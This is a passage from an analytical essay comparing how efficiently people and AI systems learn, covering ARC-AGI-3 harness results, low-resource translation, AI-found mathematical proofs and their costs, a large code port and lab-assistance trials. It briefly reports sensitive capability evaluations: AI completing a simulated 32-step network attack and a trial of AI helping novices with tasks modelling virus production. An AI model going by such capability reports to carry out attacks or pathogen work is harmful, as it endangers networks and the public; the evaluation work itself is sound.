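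First-time players also often fail at other games. In *Game2Player* (2026), people succeeded in 51.8% of first attempts at tasks from a set of 287, with up to ten minutes per attempt. They had to play in real time, while the models could pause the game at every step.

The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. A forum critic, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the rules for choosing and scoring games guarantee a high human result. The criticism of the headline is fair, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. But in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on those games under the official conditions, so people were ahead at that time.

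### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

That lead disappeared within six months. The scores below are for private games and depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and controls what information carries over between moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries over only what the model writes down. The provider adapter uses the memory features that each company built for its own models.

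| Release, 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| September/October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published both September figures for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 but only the standard-harness figure for Fable. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the harness, which is almost certainly not the standard one.

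With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. It found instead that leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood how a game worked. Astra wrote itself compact notes about the objects, the rules and the moves it still had to make.

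Astra used about half as many trials as a typical successful player in games new to both, which is direct evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that reasoning cannot replace tests. But the games can't show much about whether AI could *far* outdo people, because every game has a shortest solution. If a level takes at least 20 actions and people need 50, even a perfect player can be only 2.5 times as efficient. The scoring formula also gives almost no extra credit for beating people.

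Astra used fewer actions than the human testers but cost more per game. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Spending more on reasoning to save actions would still save money in work where each action costs as much as a ruined turbine blade.

### The gap between harnesses

Memory explains much of the difference between the two columns of scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving a list of moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again at each turn.

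OpenAI made two changes, neither of which added knowledge of the games. It let the model keep its reasoning, and it replaced deleting old moves with compaction, in which the model carries forward a summary of a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much.

In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings of this kind if they are available to every user and testers report them clearly. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, and the Foundation's own trials show why. A harness that Duke University researchers had developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but left it at 0% on another. Much of that success may belong to the researchers who designed the strategy.

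TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points above its score in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The model may still have reasoned in its visible replies, but keeping track of earlier discoveries evidently mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

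The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, who remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness more narrowly measures how well a model chooses what to write down when its notes are all it keeps from earlier moves. Both setups test in-context learning, so what a model learns in one game doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Half an hour of play is also much easier to summarize than a year of work in a foundry.

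### Practice on similar games

A high score could also reflect practice on similar games before the test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles may have helped. It cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his results can't show what training data Anthropic used.

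OpenAI released Astra more than five months after the public games came out, so the same doubt applies. The private games were designed to use different mechanics from the public ones, so memorized solutions would not have helped, but practice at exploring unfamiliar grids might have. Systems that people prepare for the benchmark can do well on it. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the Foundation's 2026 contest for such systems with 72.56%.

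In the formula D/n + d, this kind of practice increases D, the training data, and so reduces d, the data needed for each new game. The reduction is real and useful for playing more grid games, but a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether it carries over to other fields.

People also bring practice to these tasks, from years of seeing and handling objects and often from playing video games. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games with hidden rules, includes a side experiment that reduces this advantage. The researchers rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. People are more efficient than AI at the original games, but the researchers did not find that advantage in the text versions. They could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, and five games is a small sample, but part of the early human lead probably came from seeing the grid well.

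### Learning from a book

In the games, a player has to discover everything by acting. Learning most fields starts with reading, and a language that almost nobody has written about online is a good test of how well people and AI learn that way.

In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested language models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. They gave the models material from a linguist's grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters it shared with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

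By early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in the whole book at once, and it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person. It read the book in minutes, while a person needs many hours. The comparison includes only one human learner, so it doesn't establish how the model compares with people in general.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) examined which parts of the book the models were using. Almost all of the benefit came from the example sentences and their translations, and very little from the explanations of grammar. This matters for other fields. A foundry manual, for example, may explain at length how to avoid cracks but contain few worked examples, and a system that learns mainly from examples would get less from it than the result for Kalamang suggests.

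*CL-bench* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, covers a wider range of material. Specialists wrote 500 documents containing information that should not have been in the models' training data, such as invented rule systems, unfamiliar procedures and experimental data. They wrote 1,899 tasks that require this information. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1%, so it was learning something from them. Models had particular trouble inferring a law from data instead of applying one that the document stated.

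The scoring may make these results look worse than they are. Each task has nearly 17 separate requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 17% of the tasks. Meeting 90% of the requirements would be impressive for a student, but missing the rest could be dangerous when following the procedure for a furnace. *CL-bench* cannot show whether people or AI learn better because it has no score for people on the same tasks. GPT-5.1 is also now about a year old.

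### How much each learner has already read

A model that reads about Kalamang or plays a new game has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token.

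Estimates for children are much smaller and less certain. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families in the 1980s and extrapolated that children had heard between 13 and 45 million words by the age of four. Organizers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, take 100 million words as roughly what a child has met by the early teens. The ratios are then

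27 trillion / 45 million = 600,000

27 trillion / 13 million = about 2 million

27 trillion / 100 million = 270,000.

In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the gap at roughly a million-fold. At least for Qwen3, that is about right when the model is compared with a four-year-old, but a few times too high when it is compared with a teenager.

The main reply to Patel is that he compares a model's pretraining, its initial training on a vast body of text, with a person's later learning. On this view, pretraining partly stands in for what babies inherit from evolution, so it is fairer to compare what an adult and a trained model each need to learn something new.

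The reply is right about which comparison matters for a new task, but evolution can't account for the whole gap. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, while 27 trillion words take up well over 100 terabytes. A child can inherit a very good way of learning, but the genome is too small to hold that much text. Children also learn by sight, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data this way as the largest language models had read. But much of that data is repetitive, like the frames of the falling apple, and children who are born blind still learn to talk.

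People probably learn language from far less data than current models need. The difference matters most where developers would have to train a model on a field from scratch. The internet supplied trillions of words of general text, but nobody has that much text about casting defects.

### Learning a game from nothing

Some game-playing systems start with no training data, which removes pretraining from the comparison. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network on Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s. For each game, the network started with random parameters and played for the equivalent of about 38 days. The professional tester used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours.

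Later researchers also limited their systems to about two hours. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead. Across 26 games, its average score was nearly twice the human tester's. A few very high scores pulled up that average, and its median was only slightly above the human level.

EfficientZero shows that a machine can learn a game with the same amount of practice as a person, without having read anything beforehand. It needed a lot of computation for each hour of play, and it had to learn every new game from scratch. Atari's running score also gave it a reward to learn from, whereas ARC-AGI-3 signals progress only when a level is complete.

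Researchers then moved to more complicated worlds and to models that carry knowledge from one game to another. Hafner and colleagues reported in 2025 that their system DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task with many steps, without human examples. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The first Slay the Spire is well documented online, so the training data already contained a lot of information that applied to the sequel.

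### Small worlds and messy fields

The games and invented documents have one great advantage over real work for comparing learners, because the experimenter knows what there is to learn. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the game signals when a player finishes a level. A player who makes a mistake can restart the level. The median successful human attempt took 8.1 minutes.

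ARC Prize warns that the benchmark lacks the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that benchmarks built on Chollet's definition may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Astra's results make this objection more important, because a system can now score nearly 100% without showing how it would do in a different kind of field.

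Foundry work differs from a grid game in ways that making the game harder would not capture. Two castings from the same mould can turn out differently, and a crack may appear months after the decision that caused it. Success also has no single definition, because a stronger blade may be too heavy or too expensive to make. Learning rules quickly would help once the learner knew which rules mattered, but finding that out is much of the work in a foundry.

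These benchmarks therefore provide good evidence about d, the further data a trained system needs, in small worlds with clear rules and quick feedback. In these settings, the best systems already learn from fewer trials than most people. A comparable test of turbine casting would need to give a newly hired engineer and an AI system the same furnace, the same supply of alloy and at least a year. It would also cost more than $115 a session.

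## Known methods reused in mathematics and software

Mathematics and software come closest to a pure test of method reuse, whereas the grid games show little about it because they came with no literature to borrow from. Models can train on the methods that mathematicians publish in papers and programmers publish as code. An attempt takes only computing time, and a computer can often check whether it worked. By contrast, a doctor who wants to use an existing drug against a different disease has to wait for trials in patients.

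The usual automatic checker in mathematics is Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program inside it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that nobody has to trust the model when Lean checks its proof, though mathematicians must still confirm that the Lean statement matches the original question and judge whether the answer matters. Writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that needed 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. Many AI proofs therefore exist only in ordinary prose, and experts have to check them by reading.

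### Finding, applying and joining

Much of the evidence comes from problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on a website and records which remain open. An AI system said to have solved one may have found a solution somebody had already published, applied a standard method nobody had tried on that problem, or combined ideas from separate lines of research.

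In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Finding them was useful, because they were scattered and mathematicians often use different words for the same thing. However, the model had not adapted any method.

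AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of these problems were obscure and that their solutions were "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". The systems did reuse known methods, but the problems had often stayed open because nobody had looked at them. The results are therefore better evidence of how many problems a machine can try than of how well it adapts a technique.

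In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from GPT-6 Astra, and experts traced two of them to earlier papers. Scientific American describes both in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions. It depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller objected that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. OpenAI said it was meeting the usual academic standards and would make small updates to the paper.

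The other result concerns groups, which are sets of operations that combine according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way, and Astra found a group that they can't approximate this way. The key step combined an idea from a 2016 paper with one from a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". This is a clear case of joining known ideas, though both came from recent work that group theorists already knew.

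### The unit distance problem

A better example of joining distant fields is the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. If the spacing shrinks to 1/5, it has 12, because a step of three squares across and four up also has length 1 (3² + 4² = 5²). A spacing of 1/65 gives 36.

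But finer grids need many more points, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better. He expected the largest possible number of pairs to be less than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.001, once n was large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof, simplified it and traced where its ideas came from. The proof starts from the idea that each point on a square grid stands for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study much larger number systems of the same general kind. A number in one of these systems can be pictured as having a position on each of f separate sheets.

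The model used number systems in which a great many numbers have length 1 on every sheet. Two points that differ by such a number are one unit apart on every sheet, so they are still one unit apart if we keep only one. This lets a pattern that exists only in many dimensions produce unit distances on a flat sheet.

Suppose the pattern has n = A^f points and each has, on average, u^f neighbours at distance 1. Ignoring a factor of two, the number of pairs is

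n × u^f = n^(1 + log u / log A).

The exponent doesn't depend on f, so as f and the pattern grow, it stays above 1 by the same amount. If A were 1,000 and u were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1. In the mathematicians' worked example, it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. That excess is too small to notice in any arrangement a person could draw, but it is enough to disprove a conjecture about growth.

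The argument works only if u is greater than 1, and proving this requires known results. Larger number systems usually spread their points more thinly, which would cancel the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that infinite towers of systems exist in which this thinning stays limited. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna later built towers in which certain primes also break into as many factors as possible. Those factors supply the numbers of length 1, and a counting argument similar to one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh shows that there are enough such numbers.

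Other researchers had already used such towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. Those problems involve many dimensions, so looking for a many-dimensional pattern was natural. The new step was to use the towers on a two-dimensional problem.

Bloom thinks people missed the construction because it required an unlikely combination of circumstances. A good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory. Will Sawin adds that replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives the same bound, so someone who tried only this step would see no sign that the idea was promising. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a family of systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but this is hard to reason about and often fails.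 Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may be able to work on such ideas for longer without getting overwhelmed.

This is good evidence that broad knowledge and patience can beat specialists at reusing known methods, but it's less clear how large the lead was. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. Nobody had a particular reason to assemble those experts, though, and an AI system that already knows all the relevant fields doesn't need a team.

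Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If k yes-or-no hints would be enough and the remaining work takes time t, someone without the hints needs roughly

2^k + t,

because they may have to try every combination. Ten hints give 1,024 combinations, while 30 give about a billion. Gowers guesses that this proof needed few hints, one of which was simply to look for a counterexample. He thinks that the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed many more. On this account, being able to afford a thousand times more attempts makes up for only about ten missing hints. To find much harder proofs, an AI system would have to choose better which ideas to try. Gowers saw no obvious sign that the model chose less efficiently than people do, and he expects AI to solve problems that are harder to explain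 away.

### Counting the failures

A success like this doesn't show how often the same system fails. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that developers announce successes but not failures, and frequently leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the company's ten August solutions at about $2,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many.

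Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, designed its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark to count failures too. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers, and it must produce a proof or disproof that the Lean proof checker accepts. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

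Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. These raised the total to five.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had got the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that it can be as small as you like. Problem 548 dates from 1962, and Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's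 proof surprisingly short and elegant, so experts can evidently overlook a simple argument for decades.

The 14 successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600 altogether. Adamczewski and Bloom put the total cost of all attempts at over $220,000, including 172 failed attempts at 56 other problems. Counting only the successes would underestimate the cost almost 50-fold. At about $44,000 per solved problem, Astra may still be cheap compared with paying mathematicians to spend years on such questions, but it costs far more than the $200 per problem that OpenAI's August announcement implies. The Lean requirement may also make Astra look worse than it is, because a model can find a correct argument and then use up its budget while formalizing it.

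Success rates depend just as much on the choice of problems. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems that their contributors have solved but never posted online. Tao reports that at least one of four AI systems passed on seven of the ten problems in the second batch, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Referees accepted proofs in ordinary prose, and every problem was known to have a fairly short solution. The 70% success rate on these problems is therefore compatible with a 3% rate on Bloom's.

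Merely knowing that AI can solve a problem makes the problem easier. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an observer who says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved Astra's result about groups in ordinary chat sessions. Asking a model for that proof tells it which answer to look for, which is one of Gowers's hints.

### The 722 manuscripts

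OpenAI's next release, on October 6, 2026, was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service.

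Some of the results have passed a strict check. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved. Many of these solutions came from this release, which included Lean proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom's failed attempts in the summer were therefore a poor guide to what a newer model could do a few weeks later. The 17 solutions do not count as a benchmark score because OpenAI's model did not work under Epoch's budget.

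OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. A company representative said that about half of the results came out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which also cites Retraction Watch.

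Proofs outside Lean are difficult to check, even with AI help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a tool that uses leading models to referee papers. It found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three more AI reviews found no errors in the repaired version. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof again. An AI reviewer's approval is therefore not a test in the sense used here, because the reviewer may miss the same errors as the author.

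Human checking has been slow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes mathematicians as still trying to digest the release in November. Nobody yet knows how many of the 372 families are correct.

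The manuscripts also give some idea of how far the model went beyond known methods. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) had an AI system read 38 of the families and compare their main devices with earlier work. Established methods repeatedly appeared in new settings. One manuscript takes a 1983 theorem about maps that leave no point nearly fixed and applies it to a famous question about a group. Another applies a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to a question in number theory.

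Xie's survey also classes some devices as new, including one in a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. A lemma from another manuscript has already led to a further theorem about circuits. But the survey found no new theory on the scale of those that have reorganized whole branches of mathematics. These classifications are provisional because an AI system made them, the literature searches were incomplete, and Xie did not verify the proofs.

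### Porting Bun

A striking example of reuse in software is the July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. AI translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days. Genewein and colleagues list the port as an example of AI work that could eventually cost almost anyone only a few dollars.

The old code supplied most of what the system needed to know. Programmers had already decided how Bun should behave in thousands of situations, often after users reported problems, and the Zig version recorded each decision exactly. The system had to preserve those decisions but didn't have to work them out. The port is therefore strong evidence about how fast AI can translate known methods, but much weaker evidence about how fast it could have designed Bun.

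The project also had unusually good automatic checks. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript programs, so engineers can run them on either version and compare the results. Rust's compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many kinds of memory error unless the programmer marks a section of code as exempt. An AI system can read an error message and try again within minutes. But tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and some faults appear only when many people use a program.

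People still had to choose Rust, decide how closely the new code should follow the old, and judge when the new code was safe to release. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, knew the original well enough to recognize a bad translation much sooner than someone unfamiliar with it could. A harder test of reuse would be to give an AI system only a description of what the program should do, with no old code to translate and no tests to run.

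### A simulated network

Network security requires combining many known techniques in the right order. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this on a simulated network where a full attack takes 32 steps. AI completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and in 6 of 10 in a later test.

In a long chain like this, a small improvement at each step could double the number of complete runs. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, completing 30% of attempts would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and completing 60% would require about 98.4%. Ten attempts are too few to measure the change precisely, and some of the difference may be luck. Failed attempts have no consequences in a simulation, but on a real network they could alert the defenders.

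### Learning without human records

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, shows how much can be learned from quick attempts without human examples to reuse. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), Silver and colleagues describe giving it the rules of each game but no record of how people play. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training.

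AlphaZero is the clearest evidence that a machine can surpass human experts without studying records of their games. Its chess training ran for about nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. It played about 44 million games in that time, roughly 200 times the 219,000 that someone would play at 20 games a day for 30 years. AlphaZero ended up far stronger than a person in far less calendar time, but its sample efficiency was much worse. It could play so many games because the rules were exact, so a simulated game was as good as a real one and took very little computation.

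The mathematical systems had much more to start from. Tao points out that their training data includes theories that mathematicians built and rebuilt over centuries. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an "AlphaZero Test," proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, that would take this help away. A theorem prover would get only an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a claim about the size of certain whole numbers, and would have to decide whether it is true without outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s used a large body of theory that other mathematicians had recently built, so the prover would have to invent some substitute for that theory. A fair test would require a model trained without Deligne's proof or anything written about it since.

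## Laboratory science: AI advice, AI proposals and machine-run experiments

When a model writes a proof in Lean, a computer can check it within minutes. To test whether a drug kills leukaemia cells, a biologist has to grow the cells, add the drug and wait several days, and somebody needs the skill to keep the cells healthy. In a laboratory, AI can therefore be limited by what it knows, by the people or machines available to carry out its suggestions, or by the time the tests take. Researchers have tried using AI to advise beginners, to suggest ideas to experts, and to choose the experiments in automated laboratories.

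### Beginners with an AI adviser

The largest trial of AI advice at the laboratory bench took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but they could try each one as often as they liked.

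The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the internet group's small lead means very little.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and planned the trial around completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. A panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 27% and 12%. But two of the three core tasks proved much harder than the researchers had expected from the pilot runs, and a participant had to succeed at all three. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all three only 6.4% of the time. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions also counted as failures.

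The whole trial produced only nine completions, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they so combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability that AI helped is about 86%. This is fairly good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make beginners several times more successful, but they may still have provided a useful benefit.

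The signs that AI helped were clearer in the intermediate steps. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. In one task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. Those who succeeded in the AI group did so about six days sooner on average.

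Gaps in the models' knowledge explain part of the disappointing result. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner, but their orders were no more accurate. Difficulty with the physical work probably explains another part. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

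The trial also gives some reason to doubt that skills people usually learn from a mentor are always hard to learn alone. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it is such a skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with videos and repeated attempts. In that group, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed. The link was about as strong in the AI group, but less certain. General reasoning ability may help with hands-on work too, although the range of ability among 153 people is far too narrow to show what a much better reasoner could do.

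The trial measured how well AI could tutor people who were learning, rather than how well it could learn. If a beginner didn't mention that the liquid in a flask had turned cloudy, the model couldn't account for it, and if the model gave bad advice, the beginner might not notice. No model practised anything itself or pooled what 77 people had learned from their mistakes. A system that controlled its own equipment and saw every result might do much better than these novices, or it might fail at movements they found easy.

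Models have also improved since 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports a test of whether models can link changes in real laboratory protocols to their outcomes. GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for life scientists, scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. But high scores on written tests were partly why people expected a large effect in 2025, so this result is a poor substitute for another laboratory trial.

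### Drug ideas for experts

Experts can often recognize a bad suggestion before they spend weeks on it, so they may get more out of a model than beginners do. Google designed its Co-Scientist system for experts. A scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language. Several copies of Google's Gemini model, each with different instructions, then search the literature, write hypotheses, criticize them and rewrite the most promising ones (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*).

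To rank the hypotheses, Co-Scientist holds a tournament. A model compares two at a time, with the help of a simulated debate, and each hypothesis gains or loses points under the Elo system used in chess. If one hypothesis is g points ahead of another, its expected chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)),

which is about 76% for a lead of 200 points.

The ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer Co-Scientist ran. But those ratings come from debates judged by a model, so a persuasive false hypothesis could be rated above a true one. Human experts also ranked Co-Scientist against three other AI systems on 11 research goals. They preferred it overall, but only slightly, since its average rank was 2.36 and the average across four systems is always 2.5.

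The researchers then used Co-Scientist for drug repurposing (finding new uses for existing drugs), a very direct form of method reuse. They gave it 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists looked at the 30 highest-ranked candidates and chose five to test. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers next asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three to test, and one, a compound called KIRA6, worked.

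Four successes out of eight, from such a long list, are hard to judge because the leukaemia experiments had no comparison set of drugs that oncologists had chosen without Co-Scientist. Some of the first five drugs already had evidence in their favour, and one of the successes, binimetinib, is an approved treatment for another cancer. KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive to it than the comparison cells were, so a dose that stopped those two types would probably harm other cells too.

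Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five worked better than expected from the drugs' separate effects in one type of leukaemia cell, and three did in another, but only two did in both. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three of the system's highest-ranked targets. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue.

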